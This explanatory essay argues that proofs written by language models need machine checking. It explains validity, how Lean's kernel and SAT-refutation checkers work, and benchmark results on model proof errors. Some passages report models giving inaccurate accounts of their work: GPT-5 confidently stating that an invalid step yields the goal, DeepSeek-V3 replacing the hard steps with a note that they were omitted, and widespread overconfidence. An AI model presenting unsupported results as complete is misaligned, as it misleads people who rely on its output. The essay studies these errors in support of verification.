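# Why the reasoning of language models still needs formal proof checking

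## The argument and the terms it uses

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that produces text. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of writing until it can plausibly continue almost any passage, then train it to answer questions and work through problems. These models now do mathematics at the highest level but still make small mistakes. In May 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reported that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) takes this result as a reason for more formal checking. In October OpenAI withdrew three of 722 manuscripts of its model's results because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

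Formal proof checking tests an argument by machine. A person or a model writes the argument in an exact artificial language, and a program accepts it only if every step follows from fixed rules of logic. Computer scientists were using this method decades before language models could write arguments. The proposal is to leave the model free to write any argument, but to rely on the result only once such a program has accepted it.

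A language model can draft proofs quickly, but it sometimes makes mistakes. A proof checker is a program that can't come up with proofs but rejects any that contain an invalid step. The model's mistakes are tolerable as long as no proof is used until the checker has accepted it. However, the checker can confirm that a proof is valid without establishing that it answers the question the user asked.

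In *The Dialogical Roots of Deduction*, Catarina Dutilh Novaes describes deductive reasoning as a dialogue between a prover, who wants to establish a claim, and a skeptic, who withholds belief unless compelled. An airtight argument needs both roles. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman describes formal checking as a mechanized version of this skeptic.

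### True, valid and persuasive

Consider a short argument. All whales are mammals. Moby is a mammal. So Moby is a whale.

An inference is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, whatever the subject matter. "All whales are mammals, Moby is a mammal, so Moby is a whale" is invalid, even if Moby is a whale and all three sentences are true. If Moby is a dog, both premises are still true but the conclusion is false. "All whales are mammals, Moby is a whale, so Moby is a mammal" is valid, because no choice of Moby, and no change in what "whale" and "mammal" mean, makes the premises true and the conclusion false.

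An argument can be valid even if its premises are false. "All whales are fish, Moby is a whale, so Moby is a fish" is valid, although whales are not fish.

Persuasion is different because it depends on the reader as much as on the text. Someone who already knows that Moby is a whale will probably accept the bad argument, because it sounds valid and its conclusion is true. A reader who believes the conclusion of a forty-page proof is in much the same position, but the proof has many more steps where an error could go unnoticed.

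Tests of language models have often checked only the final answer. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, object that models sometimes reach right answers through plausible but spurious inferences, and that mathematicians reject a result derived that way even when the number is correct. The harm is limited on an exam question, because the examiner has the answer key. An open problem has no answer key, so the argument is the only evidence for the conclusion, and an invalid step can leave the conclusion with no evidence.

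Nor does validity come in degrees. An experiment in *SCOPE* (2026) gives a feel for this. A small research model wrote complete proofs for 218 problems, and the checker accepted none of them. Yet on held-out examples of the kind it had trained on, the same model got about 96% of tokens right (tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). The trouble lay partly in the numbers. On a control set of 20 problems, each proof contained about 14.9 coefficients, exponents and constants on average, and the model reproduced any one of them correctly with probability of about 0.79. A proof needs all of them. If the errors are independent, the chance of a clean proof is the product of the separate chances:

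0.79 × 0.79 × … (about 15 times) ≈ 0.03

So a text that is nearly all correct has about a 3% chance of being a proof, before counting other kinds of mistake. The leading models of 2026 are far better than this one, but they also write far longer arguments. On the same assumption, a model that gets 999 steps in 1,000 right will finish a thousand-step proof without an error only about 37% of the time. The assumption is crude, since a good model goes back and repairs some of its errors, but the calculation shows why a long proof can easily contain an error even when the error rate per step is low.

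### Proofs, and programs that check them

Mathematicians publish informal proofs, which are arguments in ordinary mathematical prose that leave steps for the reader to fill in. "It follows easily that" may replace a page of algebra. This works because readers have similar training, but it works less well when proofs are long. In 2013, Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems, and the repaired argument eventually ran past 500 pages. *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, says of it, "That's a lot of math to check." The proof was not checked by computer until November 2026.

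A formal proof leaves nothing to fill in. It uses an exact language, and a stated rule or axiom justifies every step. The idea goes back about a century to David Hilbert, whose definition Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, restates. A proof is a sequence of statements. Each one either belongs to a fixed list of axioms or follows from two earlier lines, where one line is some statement A and the other is "if A, then B"; the rule then permits B. With the two premises about Moby treated as axioms, a complete formal proof looks like this:

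1. Moby is a whale. (axiom)
2. If Moby is a whale, then Moby is a mammal. (axiom)
3. Moby is a mammal. (from lines 1 and 2)

The bad argument fails because the rule lets us write "Moby is a whale" after "Moby is a mammal" only if we have already written "if Moby is a mammal, then Moby is a whale", and there is no such earlier line. We can check this without knowing what a whale is or considering how well the argument reads.

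Almost nobody writes mathematics by hand strictly within Hilbert's system. Nesterov, a doctoral student at Stanford, knows of no mathematician who has tried to submit an article written that way, and he calls the idea that published proofs meet Hilbert's standard "a convenient lie".

A proof checker is a program that reads a formal proof and accepts it only if every step follows the rules. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) distinguishes this from the machine Hilbert had hoped for, which would decide every mathematical statement by itself. Gödel, Church and Turing showed in the 1930s that no such machine can exist. Checking an existing proof is a much more modest task, and a small program can do it. The generator is whatever proposes the proof or answer. It was a person for most of the field's history, but here it is a language model.

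People write formal proofs in a proof assistant, which is software with a built-in proof checker. Mathematicians mostly use Lean. Its creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that a kernel of a few thousand lines of code checks every step, so users don't have to trust anything else, including any AI that helped write the proof.

A proof checker should be sound, meaning that it never accepts a proof of something that does not follow from its axioms. Soundness does not limit what a checker rejects, so a program that rejected every proof would be sound but useless. A rejection from a real checker means only that the text as written is not a proof. The theorem may still be true, and the idea behind the proof may be good but have a gap.

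The formal statement is the claim, written in the checker's language, that a formal proof establishes. For software, engineers call it a specification. A formal statement is faithful if it means the same thing as the informal claim. A checker has no access to the informal claim, so it cannot check whether the formal statement is faithful.

### The four premises

With these terms the argument fits in a few lines.

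1. Language models make errors at every level, elementary ones included, and their prose does not show where.
2. Review by another model, or by a person, misses some of these errors.
3. A proof checker accepts no invalid step, whoever wrote it.
4. The claims that matter can be stated faithfully in the checker's language.

Therefore, output whose correctness matters should pass such a checker before anyone relies on it.

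Premise 1 is partly about where errors fall. They are hard to locate because models can fail on easy problems and sound confident when they are wrong. *The spiky mathematical intelligence of LLMs*, an essay about OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5 Instant, describes how the model failed at a piece of basic logic, then produced a good outline for a number theory problem that takes years of coursework to solve. Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested 24 models released since late 2024 and found that models often put a faulty step into a proof but rejected the same step when asked about it alone. The models apparently had the knowledge they needed to avoid the error. Many were also badly overconfident on the task where the two researchers measured stated confidence.

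Premise 2 makes only a modest claim about reviewers. Review can still be useful, and people who work with these models do a lot of it. The mathematician Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, describes asking two or three other models to find what is wrong with a promising argument, then personally reading the argument critically. The models' objections often save time. But according to Idrissi, agreement among the models does not show that the argument is correct, because their errors are not independent, and three reviewers that miss the same mistakes are little better than one. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes more generally that a neural network checking another's work can itself make logical mistakes. For human readers, the problem is volume. Miranda reports a colleague's worry that models generate text faster than anyone can read it, so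 people start to skim it and trust it.

The argument depends most on premise 3. The computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) states it most plainly in *Prediction*, writing that it does not matter if a model hallucinates nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and the model will have to try again. The talent and honesty of the proof's author therefore do not matter. For the same reason, de Moura wants the checker to be separate from the AI that writes the proofs, and sees a conflict of interest where one vendor supplies both. *Foundations of Large Language Models* goes too far when it calls the judgments of formal systems "100% reliable", because even if the rules of logic are sound, the program that applies them may contain a bug. The soundness of each checker therefore has to be established. De Moura's proposal guards against such bugs by including independent reimplementations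 of the kernel as a cross-check.

A proof checker cannot determine whether the formal statement it checks is the one people meant to prove. Miranda observes that Fermat's Last Theorem has a very short statement and a proof hundreds of pages long. With a formal proof, a person only has to confirm that the formal statement matches Fermat's theorem, not audit the pages. This saves a lot of work but concentrates the risk in the statement. "A wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof at all," Miranda writes, presumably because people stop looking for errors once a proof has been approved. Kleppmann expects a similar shift in software, from writing proofs to working out whether the proved properties are the ones people cared about. The phrase "the claims that matter" in premise 4 is also too broad, since formal checking suits theorems and many properties of programs, but not everything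 that matters. De Moura notes that a specification for a medical device or a voting system encodes values as well as logic, and a checker cannot determine whose values those should be.

Because the conclusion is about what should be done, it also depends on what formal proof costs. For a long time it cost too much for most software. Kleppmann cites seL4, the core of an operating system, which had 8,700 lines of code as of 2009. Proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle, or about half a working day for each line of the program. For most software, the bugs cost less than that. Language models lower the cost of proof because they can write the formal proofs too. Donaldson (2026), a researcher at Imperial College London, moved from formal methods to random testing after years of trying to make proofs scale. He dates the change to the models of late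 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in particular, and calls the pairing of language models with proof checkers "a marriage made in heaven". But formal proofs are not yet routine. By Quanta Magazine's count, only about a third of the results that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with them.

### Reliance, not ability

None of the four premises assumes that language models can or cannot reason. The case for checking doesn't depend on settling that debate, in which people tend to treat each error as evidence against reasoning and each new theorem as evidence for it. Someone deciding whether to build on a particular result needs to know only whether it is correct. Human mathematicians reason and still publish mistakes, and a program that found a valid proof by luck would still have a valid proof. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that leading models are often surprisingly good at planning a proof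 but unreliable at carrying out the individual steps, which makes it hard to give a single verdict on their ability.

Friedman has an objection that applies even to this narrower argument. He believes claims that Lean has verified, but he regards that belief as "basically an appeal to authority" because he does not *know* that OpenAI's theorems are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. He is right that a certificate from a checker conveys no understanding, and understanding is much of what mathematicians want. But an engineer who uses a theorem, or a mathematician who cites one from a distant field, already relies on authority, usually that of a referee and a journal. They need to compare how often a proof checker and the other authorities accept something false.

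## How a proof checker decides

Hilbert's kind of proof has one main rule and a list of axioms, which makes it easy to check but hard to write. In 1934 Gerhard Gentzen and Stanisław Jaśkowski independently described systems closer to the way people argue, which logicians call natural deduction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Deduction Systems in Logic* (2021), most writers think the distinctive feature of natural deduction is the subproof, a stretch of argument that rests on a temporary assumption. For example, someone who says "suppose it rained" and works out what would follow is giving a subproof.

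### Rules of inference

A rule of inference permits a new line in a proof when certain earlier lines are present. Natural deduction has about a dozen such rules, and five of them are enough to show how checking works. P, Q and R stand for any statements.

- From "P and Q", write P, or write Q.
- From P and Q on separate lines, write "P and Q".
- From "P implies Q" and P, write Q. This is Hilbert's rule, also known as modus ponens.
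- After a subproof that assumes P and reaches Q, write "P implies Q".
- From "P or R", a subproof that gets from P to Q, and a subproof that gets from R to Q, write Q. This is proof by cases.

Jaśkowski drew a box around each subproof, and no line outside a box may cite a line inside it. Otherwise an author could assume anything inside a box and then use it outside as an established fact.

Suppose that rain makes the street wet, that the street-cleaning truck also makes it wet, and that either it rained or the truck came. Then the street is wet. With P for "it rained", R for "the truck came" and Q for "the street is wet", the proof has eight lines:

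```
1.  P implies Q      premise
2.  R implies Q      premise
3.  P or R           premise
4.    | P            assumption
5.    | Q            modus ponens, lines 1 and 4
6.    | R            assumption
7.    | Q            modus ponens, lines 2 and 6
8.  Q                proof by cases, lines 3, 4-5 and 6-7
```

A checker reads this proof from the top. It compares lines 1 to 3 with the list of premises. Line 4 opens a box, and an author may assume anything at the top of a box. Line 5 cites a rule and two earlier lines, so the checker confirms that line 1 has the form "something implies something", that line 4 matches the left side, that line 5 matches the right side, and that line 4 is in a box that is still open. It checks lines 6 and 7 the same way. At line 8 it confirms that line 3 is an "or" statement, that one box starts with its left half and the other with its right half, and that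 both boxes reach Q. Every test passes, so the checker accepts the proof.

The checker matches patterns literally and uses no knowledge of streets or rain. If the author had replaced lines 6 and 7 with "the other case is similar", as mathematicians often do, the checker would have stopped at line 8 because the second box was missing.

Now consider an argument that reads just as well. Rain always leaves the street wet. This morning the street is wet from one end to the other, exactly as rain would have left it. Rain explains what we see, so it must have rained. Written out formally, the argument is short:

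```
1.  P implies Q      premise
2.  Q                premise
3.  P                modus ponens, lines 1 and 2
```

The checker stops at line 3. Modus ponens requires P, the left side of line 1, to appear on a line of its own, but line 2 is Q. The argument that Moby is a whale because he is a mammal makes the same mistake, which logicians call affirming the consequent.

We can see that the mistake matters by listing every combination of truth and falsity for P and Q. "P implies Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false.

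| P | Q | P implies Q |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

In the third row, where the truck came and it didn't rain, both premises are true and the conclusion is false. The checker did not need to find this row to reject line 3. But unlike the rejection, the row shows that no proof of P from these premises exists, because each rule leads only from true lines to true lines.

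### Statements as types, proofs as terms

Lean does the same job with types, an idea from programming. Programming languages sort values into types. The number 7 has one type and the word "seven" has another, and a function that adds one to a number cannot take a word. A part of the language called the type checker enforces this.

In Lean, a statement is also a type, and its values are the proofs of that statement. Proving a statement means writing an expression, or term, of that type. This can be viewed as "a simple coding trick", in the words of Lean's tutorial, that gives every false statement an empty type and every true statement a type with one value. Producing a value then shows that the statement is true.

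The rules of inference become ordinary programming operations. A proof of "P implies Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q, so modus ponens is applying that function to a proof of P. If `f` proves "P implies Q", `g` proves "R implies Q" and `h` proves "P or R", the eight-line proof about the street becomes `Or.elim h f g`, where `Or.elim` is Lean's name for proof by cases. The bad argument becomes `f q`, where `q` is a proof of Q. Lean rejects it because `f` takes proofs of P, much as it would reject adding one to a word.

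Here is a complete theorem with its proof. The symbol ∧ means "and", and `Prop` is the type of statements.

```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P :=
  And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h)
```

The first line formally states that for any P and Q, given a proof `h` of "P and Q", there is a proof of "Q and P". The second line is the term, whose type the kernel computes from the inside out. It starts with `h`, which has type P ∧ Q. `And.right` extracts the second half, a proof of Q, and `And.left` extracts the first half, a proof of P. `And.intro` joins two proofs into a proof of the combined statement, in the order given, so the whole term has type Q ∧ P. The kernel compares this with the type in the statement and accepts the theorem because they match.

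Suppose the author writes `And.intro (And.left h) (And.right h)`, with the halves in the wrong order. This term proves "P and Q", which was the premise. Lean rejects it with an error, worded in its reference manual as "Application type mismatch", because the first argument has type P where the statement requires Q. A person marking homework might well accept the term, since "P and Q" and "Q and P" are true in exactly the same cases. But the theorem was supposed to prove this, so a checker that accepted the term would be assuming the conclusion.

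The two types can match even if they are written differently. As ammkrn explains in *Type Checking in Lean 4*, the kernel requires them to be "definitionally equal", meaning that they come out the same once it has unfolded definitions and carried out computations. overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted* (2025) has a simple example. The command `rfl` proves that a thing equals itself. It proves 2 = 2 and also 3 + 3 = 6, because both sides of the second equation unfold to the number reached by starting at zero and adding one six times. It fails on 2 = 3.

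### From the user's text to the kernel

Users mostly write long proofs with tactics, which are commands for building a proof term, instead of writing the term directly. Lean's tutorial compares tactics to the instructions in an ordinary proof, such as "unfold the definition, apply the previous lemma, and simplify". A tactic may do one small thing or search through thousands of possibilities.

Lean's reference manual describes how Lean checks this text in stages. A parser turns the characters into a tree that shows how the parts fit together. Lean then expands abbreviations and passes the result to the elaborator, a large program that runs the tactics, fills in what the user left out, and produces a term in a much smaller core language. Finally, the kernel checks the term. The elaborator has to be large because it makes Lean usable, and users can extend it with their own notation and tactics.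 The kernel can stay small because the elaborator has already filled in these gaps and translated convenient features, such as functions that call themselves, into a few basic operations.

The elaborator also checks types, so that it can give readable error messages, and it would catch the swapped halves first. If a bug in the elaborator let them through, the kernel would compute the type again and reject the term.

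According to ammkrn, the kernel also checks that each theorem's name is new and that its statement is a proper type with no undefined variables. A theorem that passes joins the collection of accepted results, and later proofs can cite it by name. This reuse makes large-scale mathematics feasible. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, puts Mathlib at nearly 300,000 theorems. An author who needs a standard inequality looks it up there instead of proving it again.

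Lean accepts proofs relative to a set of axioms, and users can add their own. Overreacted's essay declares 2 = 3 as an axiom and then proves that 2 + 2 = 6, without any error from Lean. The proof is valid, but it starts from a false axiom. Users can also close any goal with the placeholder `sorry` and come back to it later. A single command reveals both by listing every axiom behind a theorem, with `sorry` listed as its own axiom. The Lean manual's section on validating proofs names three standard axioms that a reader should expect to see, and any others need an explanation.

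### Why the search need not be trusted

A tactic can contain bugs, call other programs, or ask a language model for suggestions. None of this affects the validity of the result, because the tactic must produce a term, and the kernel checks that term. ammkrn writes that tactics "do not need to be trusted at all".

This separation is older than Lean, and two designs achieve it. The first arose from a memory shortage. In 1972 Robin Milner developed a proof-checking program called LCF at Stanford. It stored every step of every proof, and long proofs did not fit in memory. Paulson (2022) recalls in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* that the machine could address little more than one megabyte. After moving to Edinburgh, Milner built a successor that discarded each step after performing it and kept only the theorem. *From LCF to HOL*, Gordon's history of these systems, compares this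 to a lecturer who rubs out the earlier parts of a proof to make room on a small blackboard.

With the steps gone, Milner needed another way to ensure that every theorem had a proof. He made "theorem" a protected type. Only a small set of functions could create values of this type, and each function was an axiom or a rule of inference. The function for modus ponens takes the theorems "P implies Q" and P, and returns the theorem Q. Given "P implies Q" and Q, it returns an error. All other code has to call these functions to create a theorem. A badly written tactic may fail, run forever or prove something useless, but it can't produce a theorem that the rules don't allow. Proof assistants such as Isabelle still use this design, known as LCF.

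The second design stores the proof. It meets the de Bruijn criterion, named after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, which requires the system to write out the full low-level proof so that a small, independent program can check it. A skeptic can then write a new checker and trust only that checker and the logic, whereas the LCF design keeps no record of the proof, so the skeptic has to trust the kernel that was running at the time. The drawback is that stored proofs take up space. Paulson, who develops Isabelle, considers the LCF design no less respectable and complains that advocates of stored proofs "betray a feeling of moral superiority".

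For proofs by language models, though, the stored version has a practical advantage, because it lets the checker be separate from the AI vendor, as de Moura wants. Lean stores its terms and can export them to a file for other programs to check. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presented the first complete alternative to the official kernel of Lean 4, the current version. It can check all of Mathlib, and using it for a second check, in case either kernel has a bug, takes 20% to 50% longer than the first check. Writing such a program is "not an afternoon project", ammkrn warns, but a determined amateur could do it.

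### Why checking is easier than finding

At each point in a proof, the author can choose among many next steps, most of which don't help complete the proof. With ten options at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of twenty steps. The finished proof gives one of these sequences, so the checker has only twenty steps to examine.

A SAT solver, an older kind of reasoning program, takes a formula whose variables can each be true or false and determines whether any assignment of values makes the formula true. Engineers use these solvers to look for faults in chips and software. They can write a formula that describes how a design might fail, and if no assignment satisfies it, the design cannot fail in that way. A wrong answer could send a faulty chip into production. In 2010, researchers tested solvers on random formulas and found bugs in nearly all of the solvers.

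The field responded by demanding evidence from solvers. If a solver finds a satisfying assignment, it prints the values, and anyone can substitute them and see whether the formula comes out true. If there is no such assignment, the solver has to supply a proof of that, called a refutation. Fazekas, Pollitt and colleagues note in *Certifying Incremental SAT Solving* that the main track of the international solver competition has required these proofs since 2016.

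A small example from Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues, in *Efficient Certified RAT Verification*, shows how a second program checks a refutation. The formula has four variables, here renamed A to D, and eight clauses, all of which must be true at once:

```
1.  A or B or not C
2.  not A or not B or C
3.  B or C or not D
4.  not B or not C or D
5.  not A or not C or not D
6.  A or C or D
7.  not A or B or D
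8.  A or not B or not D
```

The refutation adds five lines. Each comes with a list of the earlier lines that justify it, in the order in which the checker should use them:

```
9.   A or B           use 1, 6, 3
10.  A or C           use 9, 8, 6
11.  A                use 10, 9, 4, 8
12.  B                use 11, 7, 5, 3
13.  contradiction    use 11, 12, 2, 4, 5
```

To check line 9, "A or B", the checker supposes that it is false, so A and B are both false. Clause 1 then requires C to be false, and clause 6 then requires D to be true. But this makes all three parts of clause 3 false, so "A or B" must hold whenever the eight clauses do, and the checker adds it to the list. Lines 10 to 12 work the same way. By line 13, both A and B must be true, so clause 2 makes C true and clause 4 makes D true. Clause 5 is then false, so no assignment satisfies the formula.

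The checker only has to go through the steps of the proof, however many assignments there are. With four variables, trying all 16 assignments would be just as quick, but with 300 variables there are about 10⁹⁰, too many to try.

Solvers don't usually supply the hints about which lines to use. In the system that Cruz-Filipe and colleagues built, a fast but unverified program reads the solver's proof and adds the hints. A second, simpler checker, which doesn't have to search for the right lines, then tests the result against the original formula. The team proved this second checker correct in a proof assistant, and it is the only part that has to be correct. The fast program might even turn a faulty proof into a valid one without doing any harm.

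A proof is easy to check relative to its length, but some proofs are enormous. *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* (Czerner, Esparza and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest refutations at recent competitions approach a terabyte. Unless NP equals coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt, some formulas have no refutation of manageable length in any format. Engineers can still divide the work. SAtRes' July 2026 announcement, *FMCAD'26*, describes a formally verified checker that keeps pace with a solver running on many machines at once. The whole process takes less than 20% longer than with an unverified checker.

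### What the verdict does and does not show

A proof checker is a hard check, meaning that nothing about an argument except its steps can affect the verdict, including the author's reputation and the prose. In the argument about rain, the remark that the street was wet from one end to the other may have swayed a reader, but it does not appear in the three formal lines. The same version of the program, given the same proof and axioms, always returns the same verdict. It rejects a thousand-line proof with one bad line, just as it rejects a page of nonsense.

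When a proof fails, a human referee might still praise the idea behind it, while the checker's error message only shows where the problem is. But an author can put `sorry` in the gap and still have the rest checked.

According to the Lean manual, specially written code can make the type checker run forever, and a user cannot tell this apart from a slow check. If a check exceeds the user's time limit, it gives no verdict, even though a faster computer might have finished it in time.

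A rejection does not show that the claim is false. The swapped halves and the argument about rain both failed with a mismatch, but the first was a faulty proof of a true theorem, and exchanging two terms would fix it. The second could not be fixed, but showing that required the row of the truth table where P is false and Q is true. Showing that a claim is false requires a counterexample or a proof of its negation, and a checker can test that proof like any other.

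Well-designed tools distinguish between proving a statement false and failing to prove it. Lean's `decide` tactic computes whether certain simple statements are true. Given "1 is not equal to 1", it reports that it has proved the statement false. If it cannot evaluate a statement, it reports only that it failed. The SAT Competition's *Output Format* rules for 2026 require a solver to answer "UNKNOWN" if it has found neither a satisfying assignment nor a refutation. A language model's failed proof likewise leaves open whether the statement is true.

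## Errors in model reasoning, elementary and advanced

The case for formal checking starts from the premise that language models make reasoning errors at every level of difficulty. Exam scores are a poor test of this because a model can reach the right answer through a wrong step. OpenAI's o4-mini, released in April 2025, reportedly scored 99.5% on that year's AIME, an American high-school math competition in which every answer is a whole number. Arkoudas and Batzoglou gave the same model short logic problems and checked every line of its proofs. It consistently ranked in the bottom half of the 24 models they tested.

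### A benchmark that checks every line

The PROOFGRID benchmark has 15 tasks built around four activities. In proof writing, the model must supply the steps between given premises and a given conclusion. In proof checking, it must decide whether a finished proof is correct and, if not, find the first error. In proof masking, it must restore individual formulas and rule names that are missing from a correct proof. Gap-filling is similar, except that whole stretches of the proof are missing.

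Of the 15 tasks, seven use simple problems in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "implies". Five use harder problems of this kind, and three use equations. Four of the tasks are challenge versions, meant to be too hard for most models. The problems consist of bare letters, so remembering a textbook theorem doesn't help.

In most tasks the proofs are in NDL, a language for natural deduction with 24 rules. A full description takes a few pages, and the models got it in the prompt. A line of NDL gives a conclusion, the word BY, the name of a rule, and the formulas that the rule uses. The earlier proof that the street is wet, whether from rain or from the cleaning truck, comes down to one line:

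```
Q BY cases on (P | R), (P ==> Q), (R ==> Q)
```

The table shows results for eight tasks. Strict scoring counts any departure from the rules of NDL as a failure, while lenient scoring allows slips in notation. In the proof-checking rows, a model that rejected a proof got credit only if it identified the first error. The medians cover all 24 models for the short tasks and four leading models for the long ones.

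| Task | Best lenient score | Best strict score | Median lenient score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing short proofs | 99% (Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026) | 93% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 59% |
| Checking short proofs | 94% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | does not apply | 73% |
| Restoring masked items, short proofs | 98% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 97% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 52% |
| Filling gaps, short proofs | 94% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 89% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 46% |
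| Writing proofs about faulty circuits | 94% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 44% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 7% |
| Checking long proofs | 65% (Claude Opus 4.5) | does not apply | 56% |
| Restoring masked items, long proofs | 38% (GPT-5.4, March 2026) | 28% (GPT-5.2, December 2025) | 33% |
| Filling gaps, long proofs | 51% (GPT-5.4) | 51% (GPT-5.4) | 30% |

Developers have since replaced all of these models with stronger ones, but the scores show which errors went away first. GPT-4o, from 2024, wrote only 15% of the short proofs correctly even on the lenient count, and the weakest models often failed because their text was not in the language at all. The lenient checker could repair any error of that kind that Claude Opus 4.5 made. In the masking task, GPT-5 wrote the name of a rule in place of a formula 17 times, and Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. By early 2026 the best models had nearly stopped making mistakes on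 short, simple proofs, but they still failed on long ones about half the time or more.

### Slips of notation and invalid steps

Some of these failures have little to do with logic. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, described a flawless plan for one problem, but its written proof failed near the start. In NDL, "X and Y and Z" means "X and (Y and Z)", so its left half is X. Gemini took the left half to be "X and Y". This was an error, since the prompt had stated the rule, but it could not lead to a false conclusion because the two groupings are true in exactly the same cases.

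To separate such slips from bad reasoning, Arkoudas and Batzoglou built a second, lenient checker. It first repairs the syntax where it can, for example by adding a missing brace. It then checks the proof line by line and accepts steps whose inference is sound but slightly misstated. It ignores double negations and accepts "B and A" where the proof needed "A and B", the same swap that Lean rejects as a type mismatch. It stops at the first error it does not allow and records what kind of error it was.

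GPT-5.2 made an excusable slip on one of the easiest problems in the set, which was to derive "A and B" from B and "B if and only if A". The proof needed "B implies A", which GPT-5.2 validly inferred from the second premise. But it cited the rule for extracting the opposite direction, "A implies B".

Using a lenient checker, which repaired slips in the proofs, raised a model's score on short proofs by 19 percentage points on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 60% to 94%. The weakest models and the strongest gained least, because weak models rarely had a sound plan and strong ones made few slips. The checker made 41 repairs in the 400 proofs by Claude Opus 4.5, and 2,770 in those by Hermes 4, an open model.

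Some of the failures that remained were real mistakes in logic. The rule called modus tollens goes from "P implies Q" and "not Q" to "not P". For example, if rain always wets the street and the street is dry, it didn't rain. Grok-4, released by xAI in July 2025, tried to apply the rule to "B implies A" and "not B". This is like arguing that the street must be dry because it didn't rain, when something else, such as a water truck, could have wet it.

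A longer example comes from GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The problem had four premises:

```
1.  (B if and only if C) implies (C and (B or not A))
2.  B implies A
3.  A implies not (B implies not C)
4.  (A implies B) and (not C or A)

Goal:  A and C
```

Proving A is the harder half. Suppose A is false. Then B is false by line 2, and C is false by the second part of line 4. Since B and C are both false, "B if and only if C" is true, so C follows from line 1. This contradicts C being false, so A is true. By line 3, "B implies not C" is therefore false, which happens only when B and C are both true, so C is true.

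GPT-5 put most of its effort into deriving C from A, the easy half. To derive A itself, it took "not C or A" from line 4 and argued by cases. The case where A holds is immediate, but in the case where C is false, the proof just states A. "Not C or A" and "not C" are both true when A and C are both false, so A doesn't follow from them. The checker stopped at this line and reported that A was not among the established formulas.

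The faulty line assumes part of what the proof was supposed to show. A reader might easily miss this because the proof has the right structure, A does follow from the four premises taken together, and GPT-5 confidently wrote in its English summary that the cases would "yield A".

The lenient checker still rejects some proofs because of their form, even when the reasoning is sound. A DeepSeek model once argued by cases and showed that the first case led to the conclusion and the second to a contradiction. A mathematician would accept this, because a contradictory case can be ignored. The checker rejected it because its rule for cases requires both to end in the same formula. The lenient scores therefore slightly understate how well the models reasoned.

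One group of tasks avoids most of this problem by dropping the rules, so there are no rule names to mix up. In this reduced version of NDL, each step states a conclusion and cites up to five earlier formulas, and a SAT solver checks whether the conclusion follows from them. Arkoudas and Batzoglou added the limit of five after OpenAI's models tried to derive the goal in one step from all the premises. Within that limit, a valid step can be any size. The problems include showing that a certain graph cannot be colored with three colors, or that pigeons cannot each have their own hole when there are fewer holes than pigeons. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, solved 22% of these problems and o4-mini solved 6%, and notation is unlikely to explain scores that low.

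How much the slips matter depends on the purpose. They make little difference to someone who wants to know whether models can reason, and Arkoudas and Batzoglou compare penalizing them to correcting the spelling in a love letter. They also give the opposite view, that a system which can't follow a few pages of clear rules has failed at something basic. For someone deciding whether to rely on a result, a slip of notation causes delay, because a strict checker will reject the proof until somebody fixes it, while an invalid step can leave the result without support.

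### Longer proofs

The circuit problems test models on proofs that are longer but don't need cleverer ideas. Each problem describes a small electronic circuit. The premises specify what each gate does if it is working, what is true of the inputs, and that the final output is off when it should be on. The task is to prove that at least one gate is broken. All 200 problems have this form, so a model that finds the method for one could in principle solve them all. A typical problem has 10 premises and 18 letters, compared with 3 letters in the simple problems, and the proofs are about ten times as long.

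Only four of the 24 models solved more than 60% of these problems on the lenient count. Claude Opus 4.5, which had tied for first place on short proofs, solved 14%. GPT-5.2 solved 87%, but only 12% of its proofs passed the strict checker. Some models left out the hard part. One proof by DeepSeek-V3 consisted of an opening, a comment saying that detailed steps were omitted because of the proof's length, and a final line stating the conclusion. Someone reading such a comment in an article might accept it as a routine abbreviation.

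The challenge tasks use proofs of several hundred lines. In the masking version, individual items are easier to restore than in the short version, because almost no step is missing every part. Arkoudas and Batzoglou worked through some of these problems by hand and made steady progress fairly easily. Yet GPT-5.4 completed only 38% and Claude Opus 4.5 only 6%, because it was difficult to keep hundreds of small decisions consistent.

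Checking long proofs was no easier. The researchers took 50 correct proofs of between 720 and 987 lines and put a single error into nine of them. Calling every proof correct would have been right 82% of the time, but none of the four models did that well, even when they only had to answer yes or no. Claude Opus 4.5 was right 69% of the time and GPT-5.4 48%. GPT-5.4 had been the best of the four at restoring and completing long proofs, but that did not make it good at checking them.

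### The same step, accepted and rejected

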